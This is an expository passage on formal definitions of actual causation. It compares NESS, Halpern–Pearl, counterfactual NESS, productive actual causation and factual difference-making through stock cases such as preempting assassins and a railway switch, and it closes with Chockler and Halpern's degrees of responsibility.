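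Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of male applicants only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test, because a man with her credit would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected too. But Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and make her a man, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. Her credit was not a cause, because no fact we could hold fixed would make the outcome depend on it. SHAP, a common method for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs, tends to split responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit.

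The new method, probabilistic causal impact, weights the possible witnesses and scores each candidate by a weighted average, instead of checking whether *some* witness reveals a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense. On a synthetic model that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores matched the verdicts of actual causation in all ten checks. When the method holds nothing fixed, it ranks Alice's credit above her gender, which is the kind of mistake SHAP makes.

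Averaging also distinguishes causes that the original definitions treat alike. Dropping a match beside a fuel pump can cause a fire, and so can dropping one 200 feet away, where it happens to light the tail of a squirrel that then runs to the pump. The second can get a lower score because it depends on such an unlikely circumstance. But if a dependence appears only under one rare set of facts, random sampling may miss it, and finding it can take as much computation as the exhaustive search. The analyst also chooses the weights, so two analysts can give the same cause different scores.

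## Definitions between production and dependence

Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, showing that an act is a cause requires a world in which the effect does not happen, even if that world breaks the model's own equations. Legal theorists developed a test that requires no such world. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the effect, and the rest of the set would not have been enough. The legal scholar Richard Wright named this the *NESS test*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". He began publishing on it in 1985, building on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959).

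The two assassins who fire at the same moment both pass the test. The first bullet and background facts, such as the victim standing in its path, form a set that was enough to kill him, and the background facts alone were not enough. The second bullet belongs to a similar set. Neither set contains the other bullet, so it doesn't matter that the victim would have died even if only one of them had fired.

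Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, call this *weak necessity* because the act only has to be necessary for some set of actual conditions to be sufficient for the effect. The but-for test requires *strong necessity*, meaning that the act must be necessary for the effect itself. The two requirements are equivalent when only one sufficient set exists, so Wright and Puppe treat the but-for test as a special case of their own.

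The NESS test can also count an act as a cause when it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. Suppose three people vote for a proposal that requires two votes. The proposal would still have passed if any one of them had not voted for it, and one vote alone would not have been enough. But each vote is a necessary part of a pair that is enough to pass the proposal, so each is a cause.

Wright and Puppe disagree about unequal contributions. In the river example, one company releases 100 kilograms of pollutant and the other releases 60, when 80 are enough to kill the fish. Wright counts the smaller polluter as a cause because we may truthfully describe the larger contribution as "at least 20 kilograms", which is enough to kill the fish only when combined with the other company's 60. Puppe rejects this way of describing actual conditions. In her view, the smaller polluter is not a cause,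 because the larger contribution was enough alone and the smaller one wasn't.

### What "sufficient" has to mean

The test is only as clear as its notion of sufficiency. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern illustrates this with an example from Wright. Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Victoria's death, and the drinking alone does not, so Paula's act appears to pass the test. Wright answers that the set must also include Victoria's being alive when the poison takes effect, and she isn't. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death even without that condition, because either the poison kills her or she is already dead by the time it would take effect.

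Wright responds to this problem by distinguishing facts that guarantee an effect from facts that complete a causal law. A fire that reaches a house after another fire has destroyed it does not complete the law by which fires destroy houses, because that law requires a house that is still standing. Likewise, the law by which poison kills requires a living victim. The distinction is reasonable, but using it requires us to write the laws down.

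Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, does so by treating each structural equation as a bundle of causal laws. The equation V = A1 ∨ A2, for example, contains the law "if the first assassin shoots, the victim dies" and a matching law for the second. His version of the test has three parts:

1. *Sufficiency*: a set of values is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever values all the other variables take.
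2. *Direct NESS-causation*: C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if there are other values W = w such that all of these values are actual, C = c and W = w are together sufficient for E = e, and W = w alone is not.
3. *NESS-causation*: C = c NESS-causes E = e if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from one to the other.

W can be empty, as it is for the assassins. A1 = 1 is sufficient for V = 1, because V is 1 whether A2 is 0 or 1. The empty set is not sufficient, because V is 0 when A1 and A2 are both 0. The first shot therefore directly NESS-causes the death, and so does the second.

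Halpern had earlier offered a formal NESS test in which a set is sufficient if it guarantees the effect through the whole model, even after we add further actual facts. Beckers objects with a version of the trainee's story in which the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor shoots. Somebody shoots whatever the trainee does, so the empty set already guarantees the death. The supervisor's shot is therefore not necessary to any sufficient set and is not a cause under Halpern's test, even though the victim would have lived had she not fired. Beckers's version tests sufficiency one equation at a time. It counts her shot as a cause because the equation for the death gives 1 only if somebody shoots.

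### A definition from principles

Beckers and Vennekens had already used these three steps, under other names and without noticing the connection to Wright. Their earlier BV12 was one compromise between production and dependence. In 2018 they derived another from four principles:

1. *Dependence*: an act that passes the but-for test is a cause.
2. *Contributing*: a chain of direct contributions, which Beckers later identified with direct NESS-causes, connects every cause to its effect.
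3. *Preemption*: a contribution that came too late to bring about the effect is not a cause.
4. *Asymmetry*: if an act caused an effect, then in the world without the act, its absence does not cause that same effect.

Principles 2 and 3 together make production necessary for causation. Here, an act *produces* an effect if a chain of contributions leads from one to the other and nothing in the chain comes later than what it helps to bring about. Production is not sufficient, because of Asymmetry, so the definition says that C caused E when C produced E and, under do(¬C), the absence of C does not produce E.

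Beckers and Vennekens prove that E depends on C exactly when C produced E and, if C had not occurred, its absence would have produced the absence of E. Weakening the second condition gives their definition of causation, and dropping it gives production, so their definition lies between dependence and production.

| Relation | What the act does | What its absence does in the world without it |
|---|---|---|
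| Dependence | Produces the effect | Produces the effect's failure to happen |
| 2018 definition | Produces the effect | Does not produce the effect |
| Production | Produces the effect | Anything |

The simultaneous assassins fail the test in the top row and pass the one in the middle. If the first assassin had held fire, the second bullet would still have killed the victim, and holding fire would have contributed nothing to the death. Under the middle test, each shot is therefore a full cause, whereas under Halpern's modified definition it is only part of one.

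This theorem would be false under Hall's 2004 definition of production, because the bombing depended on the escort's shot but was not produced by it. Beckers and Vennekens allow omissions as links in a chain, so under their definition the shot produced the absence of an attack, which, together with Suzy's flight, produced the bombing.

They defend the change with a puzzle that Hall raised himself. Suppose E = C ∧ D, with C and D both true. A more detailed model adds an intermediate variable B, with E = C ∧ ¬B and B = C ∧ ¬D. E still happens only if C and D both do, but D now works by preventing B. Under Hall's definition, D is therefore a producer in the rough model but not in the detailed one, while under the broader notion it is a producer in both. The drawback is that "production", which Hall reserved for processes like a stone's flight, now also includes the removal of obstacles.

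### Putting times into the model

Beckers and Vennekens also depart from the usual equations for late preemption. They give Suzy's and Billy's stones separate mechanisms, with SA and BA for each stone's arrival at the place where the bottle stands or stood:

SA = ST; BA = BT; BS = SA ∨ BA.

These equations fit late preemption and symmetric overdetermination equally well. A separate list of times distinguishes the two. If Billy's stone arrives after the shattering, his throw cannot have helped produce it and so is not a cause. If the stones arrive together, both throws produce the shattering and are causes.

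Times also matter in the imagined world, because everything that happened before the act stays the same. Suppose Billy throws because he feels like it, though he would also have thrown if Suzy hadn't. Suzy throws a moment later, but harder, and her stone gets there first. If we ignore the times, her not throwing would have contributed to Billy's throw and therefore to the shattering, so her throw might not count as a cause. If we include them, Billy had already thrown when Suzy made her choice, so her not throwing could not have contributed to his throw, and her throw is a cause. Beckers and Vennekens admit that this example is exotic and that they found no case in the literature where the difference matters.

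Omissions are harder to date. Beckers and Vennekens date an omission much as CP-logic does, by the event that finally ruled out what was omitted. So if the bodyguard adds the antidote before the assassin decides against poisoning the coffee, the antidote causes the victim's survival. It would remain a cause even if the victim never drank the coffee, which they concede sounds counterintuitive. They argue by analogy that if the coffee had been poisoned from the start and two people had added antidotes, we would credit whoever added theirs first.

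### The shot that was never fired

Without the times, their definition goes wrong in the standard model of late preemption. Let the first assassin be slightly faster this time. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses, and the second bullet passes overhead. With H1 and H2 for the two hits, the equations are

H1 = A1; H2 = A2 ∧ ¬H1; V = H1 ∨ H2.

The first assassin's shot NESS-causes the death through the first hit. If he had not fired, there would have been no first hit. The absence of that hit is necessary for the second bullet to strike, since A2 = 1 alone is not sufficient for H2 = 1. The second hit would then have killed the victim, so the first assassin's *not* firing would also have NESS-caused the death. This violates Asymmetry, so his shot does not count as a cause, even though his bullet killed the victim.

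The trainee's shot drops out in the same way, as it did under BV12, unless the model allows for the supervisor to miss.

Plain NESS has no Asymmetry condition, so it gives the right answer when the first assassin fires, but it fails if he holds fire and the second assassin kills the victim. The chain from the previous paragraphs then describes what actually happened (no shot, no first hit, a second hit, a death), so under the NESS test the first assassin caused the death by not shooting. Beckers calls this an "absurd result" in his paper on AI systems, since firing would only have killed the victim sooner.

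It can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Beckers imagines that the first assassin mistakes his rifle for a flare gun. The assassin believes a warning shot would save the victim by making him duck, but he doesn't fire. Under a theory that combines NESS with a condition on the agent's beliefs, he is then responsible for the death. His attitude may deserve blame, but if he had fired, he would have killed the victim himself.

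Wright might not see this as a problem. Wright and Puppe hold that absences are among the causes in every process that involves human action, and that rules unrelated to causation limit who is legally responsible. They could accept that the unfired shot was a causal condition and deny only that it matters. That reply would not work for Beckers, who wants the definition of causation to help determine who is responsible.

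### Comparing the paths

Beckers's solution is to look at how the absence would have led to the effect. Under his *Counterfactual NESS* definition, or CNESS, C = c causes E = e when

1. C = c NESS-causes E = e along some path of variables, and
2. there is another value c′ such that, under do(C = c′), C = c′ does not NESS-cause E = e along that path or along any path made up only of variables from it.

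The effect may still happen without the act. The act's absence may even help to cause the effect, as long as it does so by a route that includes something new. The calculation for the first assassin's shot is as follows.

| Step | He fires (actual) | He does not fire: do(A1 = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Values | A1 = 1, A2 = 1, H1 = 1, H2 = 0, V = 1 | A1 = 0, A2 = 1, H1 = 0, H2 = 1, V = 1 |
| From A1 to H1 | A1 = 1 is sufficient for H1 = 1 | A1 = 0 is sufficient for H1 = 0 |
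| From H1 to H2 | Not part of the chain | H1 = 0 and A2 = 1 are sufficient for H2 = 1; A2 = 1 alone is not |
| To V | H1 = 1 is sufficient for V = 1 | H2 = 1 is sufficient for V = 1 |
| Path | A1, H1, V | A1, H1, H2, V |

The route in the right-hand column requires H2, which is not on the actual path. No shortcut avoids H2, because the lack of a first hit cannot kill anyone directly. The first assassin's shot is therefore a cause. The second assassin's shot fails the first condition, so it is not a cause. It directly influences only H2, which is 0, and the first hit is sufficient to make H2 0 whether or not the second assassin shoots.

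If the first assassin holds fire, the columns swap, so the actual path is A1, H1, H2, V and the alternative is A1, H1, V. Every variable on the alternative path is also on the actual one, so the second condition fails and his restraint is not a cause. As we wanted, the result for the same two paths is reversed when the other one is actual.

By the rule about shorter paths, the enemy's alarm clock in Hall's bombing story is also not a cause of the bombing. The ringing led to the bombing through the patrol, the escort's shot and the absence of an attack. Without the ringing, there would have been no patrol and hence no attack. This second route is shorter because it has the same steps except for the escort's shot.

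CNESS improves on the Halpern–Pearl verdicts in a couple of cases. The gang member who shoots because his leader does is a full cause of the death, because his shot was sufficient for it and not shooting would have contributed nothing to it. Someone who loads a gun that nobody fires is not a cause, whatever made the actual killer shoot. The trainee is also a cause, since his not shooting would have led to the death only through the supervisor. But by the same reasoning, the railway engineer's flip is again a cause.

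But CNESS avoids the absurd result about the unfired shot only if the model is fairly coarse. We can model the same story with an added variable W for the wound that the first bullet makes, so that W = H1 and V = W ∨ H2. If the first assassin holds fire, the actual path still runs through H1 and H2. Had he fired, the path would have run through H1 and W, and W is not on the actual path. The second condition is now met, so his not shooting is again a cause of the death.

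The 2018 definition avoids this problem if we use its own style of model, with a separate mechanism for each bullet and a list of times. The first assassin's restraint then has no path to the death, however many steps we add. Beckers and Vennekens argue that ¬H1 does not belong in the equation for H2, because one bullet's flight is not part of the mechanism of another's. In their view, the term substitutes for the missing information about time.

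### Are the two traditions compatible?

Wright told Beckers that he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation" and sceptical of accounts built on structural equations. He and Puppe complain that counterfactual questions direct attention to what would have happened if things had been different, when the issue is how things actually happened. Beckers thinks the opposition is mistaken.

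Part of his evidence is that both sides mean much the same thing by a law. Pearl describes a structural equation as a law that specifies what value nature would assign to a variable in response to others, and Wright describes a causal law as running in one direction, from conditions to consequence. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, adds that Pearl starts from the intuition that causes are necessary elements of sufficient sets. Pearl objected that the language of logical sufficiency cannot express this intuition, and Wright also insists that causal sufficiency is more than logical sufficiency.

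The mathematical evidence is stronger. Beckers and Vennekens proved that the but-for test can be defined entirely in terms of NESS-causation, applied once to the actual world and once to the world without the act. Every but-for cause is therefore a NESS-cause. They also combined the two ideas before they knew that one of them was Wright's.

The definitions still consult different worlds.

| Definition | Taken from production | Taken from dependence | World without the act |
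|---|---|---|---|
| NESS | A chain of conditions that actually held | No further condition | Not consulted |
| 2018 definition | The same chain, with nothing that came too late | The act's absence must not produce the effect | All other equations stay in force |
| CNESS | The same chain, along a particular path | The act's absence must not cause the effect along that path or part of it | All other equations stay in force |

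Checking sufficiency involves trying out values that never occurred, including combinations that the model could not produce. But this only evaluates a single equation and does not determine what would have happened. When applying the 2018 definition or CNESS requires considering what would have happened without the first assassin's shot, the second bullet hits. Neither definition requires assuming that an accurate shot misses for no reason, as the Halpern–Pearl definitions do in this case.

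In his 2025 paper, Beckers starts from dependence and defines an actual cause as something on which the effect depends in some simplified version of the model. To simplify a model, we delete an influence and replace it with uncertainty, subject to conditions that include losing no existing but-for dependence. In the bottle story, we can delete the influence of Billy's hit. The bottle then certainly shatters if Suzy's stone hits it, and may or may not shatter otherwise. Without her throw it might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Beckers reports verdicts "almost identical" to those of his previous definition, although that one grew out of the NESS idea.

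This makes a good case that one formal language can express both approaches and that a definition can consistently combine them, but it gives Wright no reason to want the combination. The most striking argument for adding a counterfactual condition to NESS is the unfired shot, and the problem disappears if we remove the first hit from the second hit's equation and record the times instead. Beckers and Vennekens say that once an act has produced an effect, their counterfactual condition changes the verdict only in cases that behave like a switch. The case for their compromise over plain production therefore depends on whether the engineer who flips the switch causes the train to arrive.

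## Backups, switches and the choice of model

In the models of the trainee assassin and the railway engineer, C is the act, D is the route it opens, B is the other route, and E is the effect. Most writers say that the trainee's act is a cause of E and the engineer's is not, yet the only difference is that the trainee's model includes a variable A for the supervisor's readiness to shoot.

Even that difference may be an accident of the storytelling. The train can use the left-hand track only if the track is sound, and a variable for its soundness would turn the engineer's equations into the trainee's. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, reply that this leaves the job half done, because the right-hand track has to be sound too. With G for a sound left-hand track and H for a sound right-hand track, the equations become

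D = C ∧ H; B = G ∧ ¬C; E = D ∨ B.

Their definition excludes the flip by a condition of *weak difference-making*: an act is not a cause if its absence would also have brought about the effect. To apply it, they look for actual facts that don't guarantee the effect by themselves, and ask whether those facts together with the act's absence would guarantee it. The soundness of the left-hand track is such a fact. The engineer might still send the train down a broken right-hand track, but if she leaves the switch alone, the train is sure to arrive, so the flip is not a cause. The supervisor's readiness doesn't qualify, because it guarantees the death whatever the trainee does, so the trainee's shot is a cause.

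But the trainee also needs a loaded gun. If H represents whether the gun is loaded, his equations are the same as the engineer's, and pulling the trigger is no longer a cause either.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim set out to get switches and preemption right using equations alone. Under their definition, *productive actual causation*, X = x causes Y = y if there are an alternative value x′ and a witness (a set W of other variables, with chosen values) that meet three conditions:

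1. *Dependence*: if we set X to x′ and W to its chosen values, Y is no longer y, and no smaller set of these variables could change Y.
2. *Production*: a path of influences runs from X to Y outside W. Every variable between them on the path changes its value under the intervention and is itself a cause of Y = y.
3. *Asymmetry*: once we set X to x′, that value does not itself meet the dependence and production conditions for Y = y.

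The witness may be empty. It can include only variables that keep their actual values under do(X = x′), but we may set those variables to any value. Halpern's modified definition instead allows any variable in the witness, but only at its actual value.

| Candidate | Witness | Dependence | Production | Asymmetry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's flip | None available, since both tracks change | Fails: the train still arrives | – | – | Not a cause |
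| Suzy's throw | Billy does not throw | The bottle survives | Her hit disappears and is itself a cause | Holds | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Suzy's stone does not hit | The bottle survives | Fails: his stone hits in neither case | – | Not a cause |
| First assassin's shot | Second assassin does not shoot | The victim lives | No steps in between | Holds | Cause |

Suzy's throw meets the asymmetry condition. In the world where she doesn't throw, her not throwing doesn't meet the other two conditions for causing the shattering, because a throw from her would break the bottle in that world too.

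Lee and Bareinboim compare their verdicts with those of earlier definitions:

| Definition | Engineer's flip | Suzy's throw | Each assassin's shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl, all three versions | Cause | Cause | Cause (part of one in the 2015 version) |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| CNESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Beckers, 2025 | Cause | Cause | Cause |
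| Lee and Bareinboim | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |

The entry for Suzy under the 2018 definition is misleading. Lee and Bareinboim tested a restatement of the definition from Beckers's later work, which leaves out the times of events. They applied it to equations in which Suzy's hit blocks Billy's. Beckers and Vennekens's own model of the story uses times instead of blocking, and in that model her throw is a cause. The entry would be fair for early preemption, where their definition does not count the trainee's shot as a cause.

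Lee and Bareinboim believe theirs is the first definition within standard structural models to get all three cases right. Andreas and Günther had already reported the same verdicts for their 2022 definition, which also uses only equations and actual values, though it allows variables to have no value.

### What the model has to contain

A definition can get these cases right only if the model contains enough detail. Lee and Bareinboim show this with a coarse model of preemption, Y = X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X), in which the backup B acts only if X does not. If the backup is certain to be ready, the equation reduces to Y = X ∨ ¬X, which is also the equation for a switch when the model omits the tracks. So any definition that uses only equations and values, and that rejects the switch as a cause, must also reject the preempting act. They conclude that the model needs either intermediate steps or a more detailed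 description of the outcome to distinguish the two cases.

The argument works only if the backup's readiness is a fixed background condition and not a variable. If B is a variable, X ∨ (B ∧ ¬X) is logically equivalent to X ∨ B, the equation for the two assassins, and Lee and Bareinboim's definition counts both X and B as causes. Suzy's throw therefore counts as a cause only if Billy's throw is a variable that we can set to 0. The intermediate steps aren't needed for this result, but they keep Billy's throw from counting as well.

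The same choice determines the verdict in early preemption. Lee and Bareinboim treat the backup's readiness as a background condition, so every remaining variable changes when the first agent does nothing. That leaves no witness, and they accept that their definition does not count the act as a cause. But if the supervisor's readiness is a variable, we can set it to 0, and the trainee's shot becomes a cause under their algorithm. The wording of their definition seems to require the same witness at every step of the path, but neither the algorithm nor their worked example of a firing squad follows that requirement. The engineer's flip becomes a cause in the same way if the model has a variable for the soundness of only the left-hand track.

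Each verdict in the next table applies to both the trainee and the engineer, because the two cases have the same equations when their models contain the same kinds of variable.

| Added to C, D, B and E | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Andreas and Günther, 2022 | Lee and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| A condition for the backup route | Cause | Cause | Cause |
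| A condition for each route | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

The modified Halpern–Pearl verdict depends on the model too. Halpern has proposed describing the railway with variables for whether each track is blocked, and none for where the train goes:

E = (C ∧ ¬RB) ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬LB).

If both tracks are clear, the train arrives whether or not the engineer flips the switch, no matter which other facts we hold fixed, so the flip is not a cause of its arrival.

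Equations can express one difference between the stories. A sensible supervisor would watch for the bullet, not just the trainee's finger on the trigger, and would step in if the gun were empty. Her equation is then B = A ∧ ¬D, which gives the story the same form as Suzy and Billy's. The trainee is a cause under all three definitions, whether or not the model mentions the loaded gun. Railway tracks don't work like this, because a train that meets a broken right-hand track cannot go back and take the left. But if the supervisor watches only the trigger, the trainee is in the engineer's position, because pulling the trigger of an empty gun would have saved the victim.

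Lee and Bareinboim suggest two other remedies for early preemption. One is to include in the description of the outcome whose act caused it. Without the trainee's shot, the supervisor would have done the killing, so the trainee's shot passes the but-for test for the actual outcome, a killing by the trainee. The same step makes the engineer a cause of the train's arriving *by the right-hand track*, which nobody would dispute.

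Their other remedy uses the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks a causal chain. The modeller marks the supervisor's act as a free choice, cuts its link to the trainee's shot and holds it at its actual value. This separates the trainee from the engineer, whose case involves tracks rather than another person's choice. But it also makes the trainee's status depend on the kind of backup. If the backup's readiness is left in the background, he is a cause when the backup is a human supervisor, but not when it is an automatic gun.

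Lee and Bareinboim cite a proof by Halpern that, under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, an event can alternate indefinitely between cause and non-cause as a modeller adds variables, even if the additions preserve the original model's counterfactuals. They prove that their own definition prevents this alternation for certain acts that influence the effect directly. Their result does not cover the engineer's flip of the switch, which influences the train's arrival only through the tracks.

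### Two clients and one server

How the outcome is described matters even when there is no backup in the ordinary sense. In an example from Lee and Bareinboim, two clients, Alice and Bob, each send a file to the same server, and Alice's arrives first. If only one of them sends a file, the server stores that person's content. If both do, the result depends on the server's policy. A lock keeps the first content, overwriting keeps the last, and merging keeps both.

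| Policy | Stored content | Without Alice's request | Without Bob's request | Causes of the stored content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Alice's | Bob's | Alice's | Alice only |
| Overwrite | Bob's | Bob's | Alice's | Bob only |
| Merge | Both | Bob's | Alice's | Alice and Bob |

The but-for test is enough for every row. Now suppose we ask only whether the server holds any file. Under all three policies, the equation becomes E = X₁ ∨ X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are Alice's and Bob's requests. This is symmetric overdetermination, so both requests are causes. The definitions that Lee and Bareinboim compare here agree on every version of the example, so the example gives no reason to prefer one of them.

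One worry is that describing an outcome in enough detail makes anything that slightly affected it a cause. Lee and Bareinboim answer that how much detail to use depends on the question being asked. Someone who asks why the bottle shattered usually wants to know why it shattered rather than staying whole, so the exact pattern of the fragments is irrelevant.

That answer is incomplete, as the lock policy shows. Bob's request counts as a cause of there being a file, although the server refused it. Suppose we keep the same question but add variables for the writes that the server accepts:

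W₁ = X₁; W₂ = X₂ ∧ ¬W₁; E = W₁ ∨ W₂.

These equations are the same as Suzy and Billy's, and under Lee and Bareinboim's definition only Alice's request is now a cause. The question is the same as before, so it cannot determine which model to use. The investigator has to decide to treat an accepted write and a refused one as different events, and the server's logs are a better basis for that decision than any definition of causation.

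### Starting from a purpose

None of this explains why anyone should want to know about dependence in an altered version of the facts. Beckers's 2025 definition starts from that question. He argues that claims about actual causes help people learn and communicate a causal model, and he derives the definition from that function.

A researcher who has tried every experiment at least once might adopt the simplest model that fits the results. A model is simpler if it allows fewer possible outcomes or if fewer of its variables influence one another. Removing an influence, such as that of Billy's hit on the bottle, simplifies the structure but leaves some outcomes uncertain. A cautious researcher keeps such models as less plausible candidates, because the experiments may not have revealed everything that can happen.

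Beckers proves that Y can depend on X in a particular case only if X influences Y, directly or through other variables. A single claim that Y depends on X therefore rules out every candidate model in which X has no influence on Y. The weakest claim of this kind is actual causation, which he defines as dependence in at least one permitted simplification of the true model. Suzy's throw is an actual cause of the bottle's shattering, because the shattering depends on her throw once we delete the influence of Billy's hit. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because every permitted simplification cuts it off from the bottle.

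The 2025 definition also corrects a fault in Beckers's earlier one. Suppose that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model includes a variable for Suzy's accuracy, her failure to throw is a cause of the shattering under the earlier definition but not under the new one.

It still counts the engineer's flip as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim prove this by deleting the influence of the left-hand route, after which the train might not arrive without the flip. They treat the result as an error, but it is not obviously one given Beckers's purpose. Someone who hears that the flip caused the arrival learns, correctly, that switches have some influence on how trains reach their destinations. That purpose fits blame less well, because a court may know exactly how the guns worked and still have to decide what the trainee did. Beckers does not rely on the purpose alone, since he accepts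 that a definition of *actual causation* must also give defensible verdicts on the standard examples.

### Factual difference-making

Andreas and Günther object to asking what would have happened without the cause. Their first account, in *Causation in terms of production* (2019), tests for causation by suspending judgement about whether the cause and the effect occurred, then supposing that the cause occurred and checking whether the effect follows.

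Beckers counts seven definitions from the pair so far. The latest, *factual difference-making*, applies the same idea to structural equations. Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, restates it in full. We keep some of the equations and some of the actual facts, and forget the rest. If C and E both occurred, C is a cause of E when we can do this so that

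1. what we keep leaves both C and E open;
2. no larger set of actual facts would leave both open;
3. supposing C, with the kept facts held fixed, guarantees E;
4. we keep the equation of everything downstream of C; and
5. each forgotten fact that is neither upstream nor downstream of C is more deviant than its opposite.

In the assassins case, we forget all the facts. If we then suppose the first shot, the death is guaranteed, without our having to imagine that the second assassin held fire. In the trainee case, we keep only the fact that the supervisor did not shoot. The trainee's shot again guarantees the death, and we may forget the supervisor's readiness because readiness to kill violates a moral norm and so counts as deviant. The engineer's flip does not count as a cause. If we keep the fact that the train was not on the left-hand track, it follows that she flipped the switch, so C is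 no longer open. If we keep no facts, the train is certain to arrive whether or not she flips it.

In *Factual Difference-Making*, Günther (2026) presents the approach as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, one that avoids the problem of redundant causes altogether. Ackermans had already cast doubt on this contrast by proving that the approach's definition of causation is equivalent to a partly counterfactual one. He also gave a fully counterfactual theory that agrees with the definition on every case Andreas and Günther discuss.

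In 2026, Beckers found a simpler equivalent. He replaces the requirement that the kept facts leave C and E open with the requirement that they do not guarantee E when we suppose that C did *not* occur. The core of the proof is short:

- By condition 3, the kept facts together with C guarantee E.
- If the kept facts together with ¬C also guaranteed E, then E would follow either way, so the kept facts alone would guarantee it.
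- Conversely, if the kept facts alone guarantee E, adding ¬C changes nothing.

So the kept facts leave E open exactly when they don't guarantee E when C is absent. The two definitions agree in every model, and one of them refers to the absence of the cause. Beckers also proves that factual difference-making is equivalent to a theory that Andreas and Günther presented in 2024 as a regularity account, supposedly a different approach.

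Two definitions can agree on every case and still differ over what explains what. Beckers grants this, but points out that Andreas and Günther argue against counterfactual accounts by saying they give wrong verdicts, so their argument cannot favour either of two definitions whose verdicts are identical. Anyone who thinks the factual version is more fundamental needs a different argument for it.

Andreas and Günther do not appear to have answered the proof in print. In a chapter that predates the proof, Andreas and Günther (2025) defend their approach under the name "epochetic analysis" and argue that it matches causal judgements better than the popular counterfactual accounts do. They may be right about those accounts, but their argument does not apply to Beckers's counterfactual version.

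### The trainee surgeon

Beckers's other objection concerns the fifth condition, on deviance. He continues the assassin's story in a case he calls "Backup 2". The victim barely survives the shot and arrives at a hospital where a trainee surgeon is on her first residency. A supervisor stands by to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The trainee operates and saves the victim.

The equations match those for the trainee assassin, and it seems just as clear that the trainee surgeon caused the outcome. But a supervisor who is ready to operate is following the norms. His readiness is not deviant, so we are not allowed to forget it, and once we keep it, the patient survives whatever the trainee does. Under factual difference-making, she therefore did not save the patient.

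Andreas and Günther could drop moral norms and treat any occurrence as more deviant than its absence, which is their general rule when nothing overrides it. The surgeon would then be a cause, but so would the engineer in a model with a variable for the soundness of the left-hand track, unless a sound track is a default state. There is no obvious reason to count a sound track as a default but not a supervisor on duty in a hospital.

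### How far judgements about cases can decide

Beckers concludes that intuitions cannot serve as fixed data if their own proponents keep revising them. In 2022 Andreas and Günther used the structure of the models to explain the difference between the trainee and the engineer, and criticised Halpern for appealing to normality, but by 2024 they were appealing to deviance themselves.

This evidence is a little weaker than Beckers suggests. Under all but one of the seven definitions, the trainee is a cause and the engineer is not, so the judgements about the original stories have been fairly stable. The explanation changed, and the verdicts on variants changed with it. As Beckers notes, people mostly agree about the informal stories and disagree about which equations represent them. A judgement about a story can therefore count against a definition only if both sides accept the model of that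 story, and they disagree about the model of the engineer story.

Some counterexamples avoid this difficulty. *What Does it Take to Make a Difference?* (2025) shows that the definition Andreas and Günther (2021) proposed in *Difference-Making Causation* can count one event as a cause of another that it does not influence, either directly or through other events. Nobody accepts that result, including Andreas and Günther, so the definition has to change.

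Judgements help much less in choosing between definitions that have passed such tests. Ackermans's fully counterfactual theory is not quite equivalent to factual difference-making, but the only disagreements he could find involve equations with at least three inputs and both "and" and "or". He reports having no clear intuitions about which theory is right in those cases.

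## From causing a harm to degrees of responsibility

People can agree about what caused a harm and still disagree about who is responsible for it. If a train hits a car crossing the tracks illegally, the train driver helps cause a death but, as Beckers notes, is not responsible for it. A hotel guest who sets off a short circuit by turning on a light is not responsible either, because the guest could not have known what would happen. Most definitions also make causation all or nothing, whereas people often hold one person more responsible than another for the same outcome.

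An account of responsibility therefore has to include what the agent believed and could have done instead. If responsibility comes in degrees, the account also needs a way to measure them.

### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far the actual situation is from one in which the act would pass the but-for test. An act that didn't cause the outcome has a *degree of responsibility* of 0. A cause has the degree

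1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we have to change to make the act critical, meaning that the outcome depends on it. The method uses the original Halpern–Pearl definition, because the modified one never lets the other variables take new values.

Suppose eleven people vote and Mr. B wins 6–5. Any one of his six supporters could have reversed the result, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before one voter could change the result, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, each has degree 1/501.

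By the same count, when one bullet is enough to kill, each of two assassins who shoot at once has degree 1/2, and each of ten has degree 1/10. If the victim would have survived a single bullet, two assassins each have degree 1, because both shots were needed. Redundancy therefore lowers each person's degree of responsibility, but the degrees do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the winning side in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the unanimous one.

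Dilution makes sense in engineering, where Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check fault tolerance, because a component with degree 1 can bring down the system by itself. It makes less sense for murder, because a killer could halve their responsibility by recruiting a second killer. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law does not generally reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the injury.

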